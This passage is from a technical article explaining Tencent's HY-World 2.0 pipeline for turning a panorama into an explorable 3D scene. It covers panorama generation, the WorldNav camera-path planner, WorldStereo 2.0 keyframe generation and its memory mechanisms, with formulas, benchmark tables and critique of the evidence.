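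For photos, HY-Pano 2.0 leads on all five measures, and its largest improvement over version 1.0 is a gain of 0.709 in perspective quality. For text, the two versions are close. Version 1.0 leads on two measures, and HY-Pano 2.0 also falls behind DiT360 on the quality of the flat panorama. HY-Pano 2.0 leads on two of the four Q-Align measures for text, although the team writes that it leads on most of them.

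This pattern fits the idea that dropping the projection helped, since only photos went through it. But the team also enlarged the model and the training data, so the comparison can't confirm this. Testing both methods with the same model and data would separate the effects.

All of these scores come from automatic judges. Hong and colleagues also used a vision-language model as a judge, but had it compare panoramas in pairs. They asked about each pair in both orders, in case the order affected the answer, and found that the wording of the tie option also made a difference. Q-Align grades each picture separately, so a gap as small as 3.404 against 3.376 is weak evidence of which model people would prefer.

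None of the five measures tests the seam, which the team calls "perfectly seamless", or whether the photo appears at the right size. A door that was 20% too narrow would probably get nearly the same CLIP score. Zuo and colleagues tested their own model more broadly, with separate measures of continuity at the edges, quality near the poles, geometric distortion and human preference.

### The large and the small model

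The *HY-World 2.0* model card lists two panorama models. HY-Pano-2 has about 80 billion parameters, and HY-Pano-2-Qwen has about 425 million. Both accept text or an image.

At two bytes per parameter, the large model's weights take up 160 GB, more than six times the memory of an RTX 4090. The model is the same size as HunyuanImage 3.0, an image generator covered in TechNode's *Tencent open sources HunyuanImage 3.0, an 80B multimodal image generation model* (2025). The model card's acknowledgements also mention HunyuanImage. HY-Pano-2 may well be a version of that generator retrained on panoramas, though Tencent doesn't name a base model.

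Tencent doesn't explain what the smaller model is either. The name points to Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models, but Alibaba's image generator Qwen-Image has about 20 billion parameters, so 425 million is far too few for a complete copy. The file is most likely an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes what an existing model does. A common type, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

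$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is 3,000 by 3,000, it holds 9 million numbers. If $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, together they hold 192,000, or about 2% as many. The 425 million parameters are also about 2% of Qwen-Image's 20 billion.

Tencent also released the version 1.0 text-to-panorama model as a LoRA, a 478 MB file in its *HunyuanWorld-1* repository. An independent project, *Qwen 360 Diffusion*, has also adapted Qwen-Image to panoramas, with a training set that grew to about 35,000 equirectangular images.

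If HY-Pano-2-Qwen is an adapter, a user also needs the full Qwen model and much more memory than 425 million parameters would take up. The team's comparison has only one entry for HY-Pano 2.0, so it doesn't show how much quality a user gives up by choosing the smaller download.

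## Planning where the virtual camera should go

WorldNav plans camera paths to show areas missing from the panorama, such as the wall behind the courtyard's well. It searches for paths that avoid walls and objects and together show as much as possible of the space a visitor could enter. It also writes a text instruction for each path to guide the model that generates the views.

A poor plan damages the finished scene. If no path covers the back of the well, the reconstruction has no images from which to build that part of the wall. If a path runs through the well, the view generator has to produce an image from inside solid stone, and the scene is then built partly from that image.

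WorldNav is a set of hand-written rules, not a trained model, but it uses existing neural networks and a navigation library to get information about the scene.

### Making a map from the panorama

WorldNav starts with distance. It cuts the panorama into overlapping perspective views, and MoGe-2, a network that estimates depth from a single picture, processes each one. The separate estimates rarely agree. One view might put the courtyard door at 4 metres and the well at 2, while the next puts them at 5 and 2.5. Multiplying the second set by 0.8 removes the disagreement. With many views around the sphere, however, a correction that suits one pair can upset another, so a solver looks for the best compromise. In simplified form, it minimises

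$$\sum_i \sum_p \bigl(\log D(p) - \log d_i(p) - s_i\bigr)^2,$$

where $d_i(p)$ is the distance that view $i$ gives for direction $p$, $s_i$ is a correction to that view's scale, and $D(p)$ is the merged distance. For the second view in the example, $s_i$ is $\log 0.8$.

MoGe-2 uses 12 views by default. HY-World 2.0 uses 42 and handles the extra work with a solver that runs on the GPU. If each view spans 90°, 12 views cover every direction twice on average and 42 cover it seven times, so a bad estimate in one view has less influence. The extra views help less when the network makes the same mistake in all of them, as it might with a large mirror.

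The program then removes the sky and the stray points that tend to float between a near object and its background, leaving the panoramic point cloud. Later stages also use this cloud to keep the generated views consistent and to correct their depth, so an error in it can affect much more than the camera paths. *Valerant* (2026), which describes a competing generator of game maps, raises a similar concern that discrepancies in HY-World 2.0's panorama can spread or grow when the system fills in the missing regions.

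WorldNav also builds a lower-resolution mesh from the panorama and uses it for ray-casting, which means tracing a straight line through the scene to find what it hits first. If the line from one camera position to the next hits the mesh, the camera would collide with something.

Next, Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba, identifies the main landmarks and obstacles in the panorama. SAM3, a model from Meta that outlines objects in images, marks the pixels that belong to each one. The depth estimates give those pixels positions in space, and a statistical filter removes background points mistakenly included in the outline. The planner can then use each object's position and rough size, such as those of a well 2 metres away. If Qwen3-VL misses the well, the planner won't create a path circling it.

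The last part of the map is the navigation mesh, which records where the camera can travel. WorldNav makes it with Recast Navigation, an open-source library that game developers use to steer characters. The technical report, *HY-World 2.0*, describes three repairs to the navigation mesh, which are needed because the mesh from a panorama is rougher than a hand-built game level. WorldNav moves misplaced corners up or down to the ground and trims the edges to keep the camera some distance from obstacles. It also joins isolated areas with new polygons.

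Some of these gaps are probably places where an object hides the floor from the panorama's viewpoint. Bridging such a gap is correct only if the floor continues behind the object, as pavement usually does behind a car, but a low wall could be hiding a canal.

### Five kinds of path

A street is a better example here than the courtyard because it gives the camera more places to go. Suppose the street runs north to south, and the panorama's viewpoint is in the middle of the road, 1.6 metres above the ground. The street ends 30 metres away in both directions, and the house fronts are 7 metres to either side. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.5 metres high stands on the east side. Its near side is 3 metres from the camera and its far side is 4.8 metres from it. The car hides its own far side, much of the pavement behind it, and a strip of house front about 10 metres wide and nearly 1.5 metres high.

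WorldNav can plan up to 35 paths, and all of them start at the panorama's viewpoint.

| Path type | Maximum | What the camera does | What it adds in the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 9 | swings up and sideways in three directions | general views from off-centre |
| Surrounding | 5 | circles a landmark | the car's ends and far side |
| Reconstruction-aware | 10 | approaches a gap in the mesh and circles it | the pavement and wall behind the car |
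| Wandering | 3 | travels to the farthest reachable points | the ends of the street |
| Aerial | 8 | repeats surrounding and wandering paths from above | the roofs |

WorldNav plans **regular paths** without using information about objects. It divides the panorama into three views, each 120° wide, and places a target in the centre of each at the view's median depth. The camera swings upwards around the target by 45°, then sideways by up to 120° in each direction. With a target 6 metres away, the upward swing lifts the camera 4.2 metres, and a full sideways swing takes it 10.4 metres from its start. In this street, a house front would often cut the sideways swing short, and WorldNav drops any path left with hardly any movement after a collision. The upward swing comes first because it gives the view generator an overview, which helps keep the background the same in the sideways views.

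To show **the far side of the car**, WorldNav uses a surrounding path. It sets the radius of the circle by the size of the object, so that the whole object fits in the picture. For a camera with a 90° field of view, this car needs a radius of about 3.2 metres. WorldNav marks 72 positions around the circle, one every 5°, and tests each against the navigation mesh. If the camera has to stay half a metre from walls, 15 are too close to the house front or behind it. The other 57 form an arc of 280°. WorldNav joins them, trims any ends that stray from the circle, and finds a route from the panorama's viewpoint to the nearer end of the arc. From either end, the camera points along the pavement and captures the car's far side at an angle. This works only if the navigation mesh includes the pavement, which may depend on one of the bridges.

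The surrounding path keeps the car in the centre of the picture, so it may show little of the house front behind. To plan **reconstruction-aware paths**, HY-World 2.0 looks for such gaps directly, using the false triangles that stretch from a near object to its background. At the front corner of the car, two neighbouring points of the mesh might be 1° apart as seen from the camera. One is on the car, 3.75 metres away, and the other is on the house front, 8.75 metres away. The triangle that joins them is 5 metres long but only 7 to 15 centimetres wide, and this long, thin shape indicates a gap.

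WorldNav collects the triangles that are too long for their width. Where many of them cluster, it keeps one representative point (non-maximum suppression) and links that point to the nearest landmark. It then searches for a position where the camera can view the gap at a suitable vertical angle. If several qualify, it picks the one with the longest view across the navigation mesh. From there, the camera circles the gap while pointing at it.

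The test can also flag gaps that don't exist. The road 30 metres away is fully visible, but the camera views it at such a low angle that its triangles are about 19 times as long as they are wide. A strict threshold would flag the road as a gap, while a loose one could miss a real gap behind a shallow object such as a bench against a wall. The technical report calls the threshold heuristic.

**Wandering paths** go to the ends of the street. To find the farthest point, WorldNav uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest routes. The start has distance 0, and every other point $v$ on the navigation mesh gets the distance

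$$d(v) = \min_u\,\bigl[d(u) + \ell(u,v)\bigr],$$

where $u$ runs over the neighbours of $v$ and $\ell(u,v)$ is the length of the step between them. The algorithm works outwards from the start and always settles the closest remaining point next. The result is a map of travel distances that takes obstacles into account. A point on the pavement behind the car might be 6 metres away in a straight line but about 9 metres on foot.

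The program then divides the navigation mesh into eight 45° sectors around the start and picks the point in each with the greatest travel distance. In this street, those distances are about 30 metres to the north and south, 17 metres in the diagonal sectors, and 7 metres to the west. The program keeps only three wandering paths from the eight sectors. Keeping the longest three would be sensible, since they would include both ends of the street.

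Those ends need the extra views. In a panorama 3,600 pixels wide, the stretch of road from 15 to 30 metres away is only about 30 rows of pixels high. Without new views, a visitor who walked there would see a smeared image of the road.

The **aerial paths** come last. They repeat the surrounding and wandering paths with the camera pitched 45° higher. There are at most eight, because surrounding paths are limited to five and wandering paths to three. If the camera swings up around its target, as on the regular paths, a circle around the car rises by about 2.3 metres, enough to show the car's roof but not the tops of the houses. On a path that looks at something 20 metres away, the same angle lifts the camera 14 metres, above a two-storey house. WorldNav lowers the angle when the view would cut into the mesh. The panorama doesn't show the roofs from above, so the view generator has to invent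 nearly all of what these paths reveal.

### What the evidence covers

Planning takes 182 of the 712 seconds HY-World 2.0 needs to generate a world on Nvidia H20 GPUs, more than the 127 seconds it spends training the Gaussians.

The HY-World team tested whether the paths are worth this effort by adding them in stages and comparing pictures of the resulting scenes. Regular paths removed most of the large holes left by the panorama alone, but the sides and backs of a car, a cabin and an arcade machine stayed incomplete. Surrounding and reconstruction-aware paths filled those in. Wandering paths then sharpened distant walls and floors, and aerial paths made high viewpoints usable.

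The pictures do support the basic claim that a camera has to leave the centre. They say much less about these five rules in particular. Each stage added more views as well as a new kind of path, so nine extra regular paths might have repaired some of the same holes. The team also added surrounding and reconstruction-aware paths together, which leaves open whether the search for stretched triangles helps beyond simply circling the main objects. And there is no measurement of coverage, such as

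$$C = \frac{\text{surface area visible in at least one view}}{\text{surface area a visitor could see}}.$$

A program could calculate this exactly in scenes made with Unreal Engine, which the team already uses for training data. The comparison would be fair if each set of paths had the same number of views.

Later planners calculate which viewpoints to use. *WorldExpand* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a project that shares several members with the HY-World team, places candidate cameras on rings around the panorama's viewpoint. It then draws the point cloud as seen from each candidate and counts the pixels that receive no points. The count would be close to zero for a camera 10 centimetres from the centre and high for one on the pavement behind the car.

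Yin and colleagues choose one candidate from each of four quadrants so that the best ones don't crowd into one direction. They rotate the dividing lines to minimise the total distance from the centre to the scene's boundary along those lines. In the example street, the total is 74 metres when the lines run along and across the street, and about 40 when they run diagonally. The method therefore picks the diagonals, which puts each end of the street in the middle of a quadrant.

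This count depends on the actual layout, whereas WorldNav's fixed angles adjust to it only when something blocks the way. One drawback is that a view with many empty pixels gives the generator little to follow. Yin and colleagues report better pictures than two earlier panoramic-video models, with a PSNR of 20.16 decibels against 17.30 for the stronger one. But all the models generated views at the same target positions, so this result doesn't show that Yin and colleagues chose better positions. They also didn't compare their method with WorldNav.

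The planner in *ABot-3DWorld 0* (2026), from the Chinese map service AMAP, uses nearly the same tools as WorldNav, including MoGe-2, Recast, Qwen3-VL and SAM3. It generates a large pool of paths, scores them for coverage, views of interesting objects and usefulness to the reconstruction, and discards near-duplicates. *ABot-3DWorld 0* argues that its paths can be shorter than WorldNav's because every frame is a full panorama.

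One practical advantage of WorldNav's fixed rules is that developers can read and change them. Tencent released the planner's code on 18 May 2026, according to the *HY-World 2.0* model card. For example, someone who builds only interiors could remove the aerial paths without training anything.

### How far a scene can extend

The single starting point is harder to change. The navigation mesh covers only the ground that the panorama shows, plus the bridges, and the wandering paths stop at its edge. If a side street begins behind the last house, the panorama doesn't show it. The camera may reach the corner and look in, and the view generator will then invent a few metres of the street. But WorldNav has already planned the paths by then, so none of them continues around the corner.

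HY-World 2.0 generates views that let a visitor walk well beyond the centre of a scene built from one panorama. *SphericalDreamer* (2026) describes the camera's short range in such scenes as a basic weakness, which is too harsh for HY-World 2.0. How far the visitor can walk still depends on the input. A panorama from the middle of a long street can give a scene 60 metres long, while one from a small room with a closed door gives only the room.

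Using several panoramas would remove that limit. *SphericalDreamer* fuses them into one larger world. *ABot-3DWorld 0* gives each panorama its own point cloud and joins neighbouring clouds on a common scale, which can extend a scene from one room to a whole flat, or from one stretch of road to a city block. A second panorama at the corner would give WorldNav a new starting point with a view down the side street, but it would have to match the first wherever the two overlap.

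## Generating new views as separate keyframes

WorldNav supplies the camera paths. WorldStereo 2.0, which has about 17 billion parameters, starts from one view of the panorama and generates the keyframes along each path.

The model is an upgrade of WorldStereo 1.0, which generated ordinary video clips. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (*WorldStereo*, 2026) built version 1.0 on Wan2.1, an open video model from Alibaba.

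### Why ordinary video suits reconstruction badly

Reconstruction depends on seeing the same thing from different positions. If a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels moves 2 centimetres sideways between two video frames, a door handle 4 metres away shifts by 500 × 0.02 / 4 = 2.5 pixels. A one-pixel error in measuring that shift could put the calculated distance anywhere from 2.9 to 6.7 metres. If the camera moves 40 centimetres instead, the handle shifts by 50 pixels, and a one-pixel error gives a distance between 3.9 and 4.1 metres. A slow clip contains some frames with camera positions far apart, but most of the model's computation goes into the near-duplicates in between.

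A faster camera would give more varied frames, but they would be harder for the video encoder to compress well. The encoder typically packs four frames into one latent. If a picture is 800 pixels wide with a 90° field of view, and the camera turns 3.5° per frame, the middle of the picture moves about 24 pixels each frame, or three positions on the latent grid. One grid position then has to describe four different patches of wall with the same number of values it would have for a single still patch, and the decoded frames tend to have motion blur and bent shapes. The technical report, *HY-World 2.0*, treats repetitive frames and these distortions as linked problems, since this kind of compression works best when the camera moves slowly and the frames repeat each other.

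The first three rows below come from the technical report's comparison of WorldStereo 2.0 with two standard ways of generating video. The last row is based on Zhang and colleagues' explanation of why each approach is hard to use for reconstruction.

| | Native video diffusion | Autoregressive video | WorldStereo 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames that influence each other | all frames, in both directions | earlier frames influence later ones | all frames on a path, in both directions |
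| Camera paths | one long path | one long path | several of medium length |
| Latent space | video clip | video clip | keyframe images |
| Main difficulty | lower quality, very high computing cost | imprecise camera, errors that build up | separate paths can contradict each other |

A native video diffusion model generates the whole clip in one pass, so a single clip has to show every part of the scene. The number of comparisons in its attention layers grows with the square of the clip's length. If WorldNav's 35 possible paths were equally long, generating them all in one pass would need 1,225 times as many comparisons as generating one path. Generating them separately would need only 35 times as many.

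An autoregressive model such as WorldPlay reduces computation by generating video piece by piece, but errors in each piece carry over into the next. If each piece made a door 1% wider than the last, the door would be 35% too wide after 30 pieces.

Zhang and colleagues chose several medium-length clips for version 1.0, partly because ordinary video models have better open-source support than long-video or autoregressive ones. Version 2.0 keeps the separate paths and replaces the clips with keyframes.

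### Encoding each keyframe as a picture

Most video encoders already encode the first frame of a clip by itself, with zeros in place of the missing earlier frames. This preserves the detail of a photo that a user wants to animate. The Keyframe-VAE treats every keyframe as a first frame, so it is more a new use of an existing encoder than a new network.

For training, the team takes a sparse set of frames from footage with known camera poses. The encoder processes each frame $V_i$ separately and produces a latent $F_i$:

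$$V_i \in \mathbb{R}^{1\times H\times W\times 3} \;\longrightarrow\; F_i \in \mathbb{R}^{1\times \frac{H}{8}\times\frac{W}{8}\times C}.$$

$H$ and $W$ are the picture's height and width, the 3 stands for red, green and blue, and $C$ is the number of values at each position of the latent. The leading 1 is the number of frames, which stays the same because the encoder doesn't compress over time. The diffusion network denoises the latents of all the keyframes on a path together, and the decoder then turns each latent into a picture separately.

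Zhang and colleagues tested version 1.0 with 81-frame clips. An encoder that keeps the first frame separate and groups the other 80 in fours turns each clip into 21 latents. The Keyframe-VAE also produces 21 latents, one for each of 21 keyframes, so the diffusion network has the same amount to process. A video camera turning 1° per frame would cover 80° over the clip. Keyframes 4° apart cover the same 80°, and each has its own latent instead of sharing one with three others.

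Using separate keyframes produces 60 fewer pictures. The HY-World team argues that most of the missing frames would have repeated their neighbours and added little to the reconstruction. This is plausible, although a direct test would reconstruct the same scene from both sets of pictures and compare the results. The team also shows example pictures in which the Keyframe-VAE keeps details that the video encoder smears, most visibly when the viewpoint changes a lot. Because the keyframes are separate, several processors can encode and decode them in parallel.

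The team credits the idea to *FlashWorld* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Tengfei Wang, the contact for HY-World 2.0, worked on both projects. FlashWorld generates 24 keyframes at once and encodes each separately, turning a 704-by-480-pixel picture into a 44-by-30 grid. To get views that differ enough, Li and colleagues took every fifth to twelfth frame from one dataset of indoor footage, and every second to fourth frame from a more general dataset.

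FlashWorld started from a video model even though it generates separate pictures. The video model learned the task faster than the image models used in earlier work, and its stronger compression left room for more views. FlashWorld produces Gaussians directly and finishes a scene in nine seconds on one H20 GPU. WorldStereo 2.0 takes only the treatment of keyframes from FlashWorld. It leaves the 3D structure to the next stage and compresses each picture less, by a factor of eight in each direction instead of 16.

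### Steering the camera

The model needs to know what the camera should see from each new position. HY-World 2.0 supplies this partly as a rough drawing. A depth network estimates the distance of every pixel in the reference view, and a program lifts the pixels to points in space and draws them again from each pose on the path. The technical report writes the calculation as

$$P_i(x) \simeq R_i^{c\to w}\,D(x)\,K_i^{-1}\,\hat{x}.$$

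This is the same formula that gave the door handle's position in space. Here $\hat{x}$ is $[u, v, 1]$, $D(x)$ is the depth, and the pose matrix $R_i^{c\to w}$ includes the camera's position.

The index $i$ refers to the target view, which makes the line slightly confusing, because lifting a pixel requires the lens and pose of the reference camera. The target camera comes in when the program draws the resulting point $X$:

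$$\hat{x}_i \simeq K_i\,(R_i^{c\to w})^{-1}X.$$

Dividing the result by its third number gives the pixel where the point belongs in the new view.

Suppose the camera in the courtyard faces the well, which is 1 metre wide and 2 metres away, with the wall 4 metres away. The camera then moves 1 metre to the right without turning. Treating the well as flat, the program draws it from 375 to 125 pixels left of the centre. This leaves an empty strip 125 pixels wide between the well's right edge and the centre of the picture, where the well hid a metre of wall in the reference view. The diffusion model has to fill the strip with stone that matches the wall on either side.

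The points also fix the scale of the movement. A 1-metre step changes the view a lot in a small room but very little in a large square, and the drawing shows the model how far each object should shift. But the drawing shows nothing in the empty strip or the sky, and very little when the camera turns away from the reference view.

HY-World 2.0 also gives the model the line of sight through every pixel as a Plücker ray. Each ray consists of six numbers, $(o \times d,\; d)$, where $o$ is the camera's position and $d$ is the direction of the line of sight. Two cameras that stand side by side and face the same way have the same $d$ at each pixel, but $o \times d$ distinguishes them because it depends on where the line runs through space.

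The Keyframe-VAE encodes the point drawings, and a small transformer combines them with the rays to guide the main network. The team trains this camera branch from scratch. During this first training stage, the points come only from the reference view, and the model can depart from them, which helps when the estimated depth is wrong.

### How closely the model follows a path

The later stages treat each keyframe as the view from the pose that WorldNav specified. If the view is off by 2° to one side, a wall 10 metres away ends up about 35 centimetres from where it should be. An accurate viewing direction can therefore matter more to the scene than an attractive picture.

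The HY-World team tested this on 100 images unlike the training data, with difficult camera paths. Zhang and colleagues describe the method they used for a similar test of version 1.0. They generated a video along a known path, had WorldMirror estimate the camera's pose from the generated frames, and compared those poses with the requested ones. For a requested rotation $R$ and an estimated rotation $\hat{R}$, the usual measure of the error is the angle between them:

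$$\theta = \arccos\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\hat{R}R^\top)-1}{2}.$$

Translation error measures the difference in the camera's movement. Absolute trajectory error usually measures the difference in position along the whole path, after the two paths are aligned as closely as possible.

The versions of WorldStereo in this test had camera control but no memory. SEVA is another model that generates views from chosen camera positions, and WorldCompass is part of HY-World 1.5. Lower scores are better for the three error measures, and higher scores are better for the rest.

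| Measure | SEVA | Gen3C | WorldPlay | WorldCompass | WorldStereo 1.0 | WorldStereo 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation error | 1.690 | 0.944 | 3.481 | 3.452 | 0.762 | **0.492** |
| Translation error | 1.578 | 1.580 | 1.288 | 1.068 | 1.245 | **0.968** |
| Trajectory error | 2.879 | 2.789 | 2.722 | 2.379 | 2.141 | **1.768** |
| Q-Align | 3.232 | 3.353 | 3.628 | 3.615 | 4.149 | **4.205** |
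| CLIP-IQA+ | 0.479 | 0.489 | **0.552** | 0.548 | 0.547 | 0.544 |
| Aesthetics | 4.623 | 4.863 | 5.103 | 5.111 | 5.257 | **5.266** |
| Match with input | 77.16 | 82.33 | 86.79 | 85.51 | 89.05 | **89.43** |

WorldStereo 2.0 has 35% less rotation error, 22% less translation error and 17% less trajectory error than version 1.0. Its rotation error is about half of Gen3C's. Its lead in translation is smaller, with WorldCompass's error within about 10% of its own.

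WorldStereo 2.0 ranks fourth on CLIP-IQA+, which uses CLIP to rate picture quality. It scores 0.544, behind WorldPlay (0.552), WorldCompass and WorldStereo 1.0. The differences are small, and WorldStereo 2.0 scores well above WorldPlay on Q-Align. The *HY-World 2.0* model card repeats this comparison but omits WorldPlay and WorldCompass, so it shows only WorldStereo 1.0 ahead on CLIP-IQA+.

The errors are useful for ranking models within this test, but they are hard to interpret on their own because the technical report gives no units. The rotation errors can't be average angles in radians, because the largest possible angle is π (about 3.14) and WorldPlay's figure is 3.481.

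The errors also depend heavily on the choice of paths. In Zhang and colleagues' test, which also used 100 images, Gen3C had a rotation error of 0.220, less than a quarter of its error here. SEVA had a lower error than Gen3C in that test, at 0.171, but a much higher one in this test. The improvement over version 1.0 is easier to trust because the two models are closely related and the errors fall on all three measures.

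### Retraining the network for keyframes

A video model is trained on frames that differ only slightly, and each of its latents encodes several frames. Keyframes differ more from one another, and each has its own latent. The network has to adapt to both changes, so the team had to decide how much of it to retrain.

Each block of the network contains three kinds of layer. Self-attention layers pass information between positions in the picture and between keyframes, cross-attention layers bring in the text instruction, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. Training WorldStereo 1.0 changed only the weights of the camera branch, leaving all three kinds of layer frozen. For version 2.0, the team also trained the self-attention layers but kept the other two kinds frozen.

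The team made this choice based on experiments. The table shows the main results, including a user study of camera control and picture quality.

| Frozen layers | Encoder | Rotation error | Translation error | Trajectory error | Q-Align | Users: camera | Users: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole main network (version 1.0) | video | 0.762 | 1.245 | 2.141 | 4.149 | 84.85% | 46.46% |
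| whole main network | keyframe | 0.768 | 1.149 | 2.027 | 4.060 | – | – |
| none | keyframe | 0.578 | 1.115 | 2.245 | **4.237** | **93.81%** | 60.61% |
| cross-attention | keyframe | 0.684 | 1.243 | 2.111 | 4.181 | 93.13% | 60.95% |
| cross-attention and feed-forward | keyframe | **0.492** | **0.968** | **1.768** | 4.205 | 92.44% | **64.39%** |

Changing only the encoder achieves little. The translation and trajectory errors fall by 8% and 5%, the rotation error barely changes, and Q-Align drops. The team considers this comparison unfair to the Keyframe-VAE because the frozen network was never trained on the new kind of latent.

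Training the whole network gives the highest automatic scores for picture quality, but also the largest trajectory error of the five versions. The team attributes this to overfitting, in which the model adapts too closely to its training scenes and the overall style of its pictures drifts away from the input. A painted courtyard, for example, might take on the look of the training footage. Freezing the two kinds of layer makes the trajectory error 21% lower than with full training. This is probably because wider spacing mostly changes how views relate to one another, which self-attention handles, while the other layers hold much of what the model has already learned about text and appearance.

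However, the results don't improve steadily as the team freezes more layers. The rotation error is 0.578 with full training, 0.684 with only the cross-attention frozen, and 0.492 with the feed-forward layers frozen too. If overfitting were the whole explanation, freezing only the cross-attention should probably have produced an error between the other two. Repeated training runs would show how much of this pattern is due to chance.

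The team relied more on the user study than on automatic measures to choose a version, because it found that those measures often disagree with human perception. Users liked the final version's picture quality best but rated its camera control slightly below the fully trained model's, even though the final version had smaller measured errors. The team reported percentages but not the number of participants, so gaps of one to four points may mean little. The improvement over version 1.0 is much larger, at 8 points for camera control and 18 for picture quality.

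It is less clear how much of that improvement comes from keyframes. Version 1.0 combines a video encoder with a frozen network, while the successful versions combine the Keyframe-VAE with a partly or fully retrained network. The comparison doesn't include a video encoder with a retrained network, so some of the gain could come from training more of the model.

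## Keeping the generated views consistent with one another

WorldNav produces up to 35 camera paths, and WorldStereo 2.0 generates the views along each one in a separate run that starts from its own random noise. In the example street, one path circles the parked car and another approaches the gap behind it. Both show the car's far side, which the panorama doesn't show. One run might give the car two plain doors, and the other might add a dent and a taxi firm's logo. Both versions fit the panorama, but they can't both be views of the same car.

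When Zhang and colleagues ran WorldStereo 1.0 without any memory of earlier runs, it added objects to the new views at random. They gave the model two memories, and WorldStereo 2.0 keeps both in modified form. Global-geometric memory is a point cloud that shows the model where things are. Spatial-stereo memory is a set of images the model can copy detail from. The HY-World team first trains the model to follow a camera path, then trains it to use the memories.

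### Following the point cloud

In the first training stage, the model learns to treat the drawing of points as a rough hint. Zhang and colleagues found that the model then ignored most of the geometry, even when the points were perfectly accurate.

In the second stage, the team adds points from other views of the same training scene:

$$P^{\mathrm{glo}} = [P^{\mathrm{ref}}, \hat{P}].$$

Here $P^{\mathrm{ref}}$ contains the reference view's points and $\hat{P}$ contains the additional points. The additional points show surfaces that are hidden in the reference view but visible in the pictures the model has to produce. A model that doesn't use them now makes larger errors, so training pushes it to follow the geometry.

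A complete set of points would make the task too easy, because the model would never have to fill a gap. For version 1.0, Zhang and colleagues took points from only one to four extra views. They also deleted 30% to 70% of the depth pixels at random and blanked out a rectangle covering 20% to 70% of the depth map.

When the finished model generates a scene, the drawing shows the panoramic point cloud that WorldNav made during planning. The cloud covers every direction, so the drawing can still show points for the houses across the street when the camera turns away from its starting view.

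However, the cloud has no points for the car's far side. Seen from the pavement, the points on the side facing the road show through where the far doors should be. The drawing therefore fixes the car's position and length but gives no information about dents or logos on that side. Version 1.0 filled such gaps by reconstructing each finished clip with WorldMirror and adding the resulting points to the cloud, so later paths had some geometry for the far side. Version 2.0 uses the panorama's cloud for every path. This keeps errors in the generated pictures out of the cloud, but it leaves the far side of the car to the other memory.

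### Copying detail from earlier pictures

Before generating a path, the system searches its stored pictures for the ones that overlap most with the new views, comparing the volumes of space in front of the cameras. It then places each retrieved picture beside the keyframe it resembles, as the right half of a double-width picture. Zhang and colleagues took this idea from stereo matching, which finds the same point in two pictures, and from a method that fills in one half of a picture using the other.

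The model needs to treat the two halves as views of the same place. It does this through position labels, which a transformer uses to tell where each token belongs. WorldStereo 2.0 uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates the vectors $q$ and $k$ in the attention formula by an angle proportional to their position. For positions $m$ and $n$,

$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)\cdot(R_{n\theta}\,k) = q\cdot R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k,$$

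so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are, not on where they are in absolute terms. Each token has a label for time as well as for its row and column.

Suppose the model is generating the seventh of 21 keyframes, and each latent is 100 positions wide. The new keyframe occupies columns 0 to 99, and the retrieved picture beside it occupies columns 100 to 199. Both have time label 7. If a wheel is 40 columns into the new keyframe and 60 columns into the retrieved picture, it appears at columns 40 and 160 with the same time label. Attention can then copy the hubcap's pattern from the retrieved picture to the new keyframe. If the retrieved picture were instead added to the end of the sequence as frame 22, the network would treat it as what the camera sees after leaving the path, although it might show a place the camera passed near the start.

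Zhang and colleagues' original version used the same side-by-side layout, but the HY-World team changed most of what surrounds it.

| | WorldStereo 1.0 | WorldStereo 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Where retrieved pictures enter | a separate branch of 20 layers | the main network |
| Number retrieved | one for every fourth frame | only the most relevant, up to a cap |
| What a new view can attend to in the memory layers | its own retrieved picture | all new and retrieved pictures for the path |
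| Guide to matching regions | an image that colours each pixel by its 3D position | the pose of each camera, as seven numbers |

The change in the last row is surprising because Zhang and colleagues had found the coloured position images critical for matching the right regions. But making those images requires accurate, well-aligned depth, which limited the training data. Version 2.0 instead passes each camera's pose through a small three-layer network and adds the result to the picture's tokens. The added values start at zero, so the model begins this stage of training with its behaviour unchanged and gradually learns to use the poses.

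The model needs training scenes with more than one camera path to learn to copy from retrieved pictures, but such scenes are rare in real footage. The team therefore takes two overlapping sections from one video. In a 90-frame video, frames 1 to 60 could be the target and frames 31 to 90 the source of retrieved pictures, an overlap of 50%. The overlap varies between 30% and 90%. Some retrieved frames always lie outside the target section, so the model can't just interpolate between them. The team also renders scenes in Unreal Engine with several camera paths each, and retrieves pictures from a different path using the same volume comparison as the finished system.

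### How the memory bank grows

The stored pictures form the memory bank. It starts with ordinary perspective views cut from the panorama. After each path, the system adds the new keyframes and their camera poses. Once a keyframe from the first path shows the car's far doors, the system can retrieve that picture on later paths and draw the same doors.

The order of the paths therefore matters. Zhang and colleagues tested several orders on ten panoramic scenes with version 1.0, using four paths per view: an orbit, an upward swing, and swings to the right and left. They scored how much the retrieved pictures overlapped with the new views. The scores for the four paths totaled 167.2 when the bank held only the panorama's 24 views, and 177.1 when it grew after each path in the order they chose. The orbit, which came first, gained 0.9, and the left swing, which came last, gained 4.3. About 45%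 of the retrieved pictures were generated. Zhang and colleagues put the right and left swings last because the reconstruction depends on them most.

WorldStereo 2.0 limits retrieval to fewer pictures than the path has keyframes. If it retrieves eight pictures for a path with 21 keyframes, attention covers 29 pictures. Retrieving one picture for every keyframe would raise the total to 42 and require about twice as many comparisons.

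Later paths follow whatever the first path invents for the car's far side, including any mistakes, so a door with two handles may appear from every angle. The retrieval can also pick an unhelpful picture, because overlap in space doesn't account for objects that block the view. For example, a camera on the pavement looking back at the car covers much of the same volume as the panorama's view from the road, but the two show opposite sides of the car. Sun and colleagues described the same weakness in WorldPlay's lookup.

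### Training with damaged inputs

In use, both memories contain errors. The point cloud comes from estimated depth, and most of the pictures from earlier paths are slightly wrong. A model trained only on clean examples would copy these errors into new views, which would then enter the memory bank. The HY-World team deliberately damages the training inputs to make the model less sensitive to these errors.

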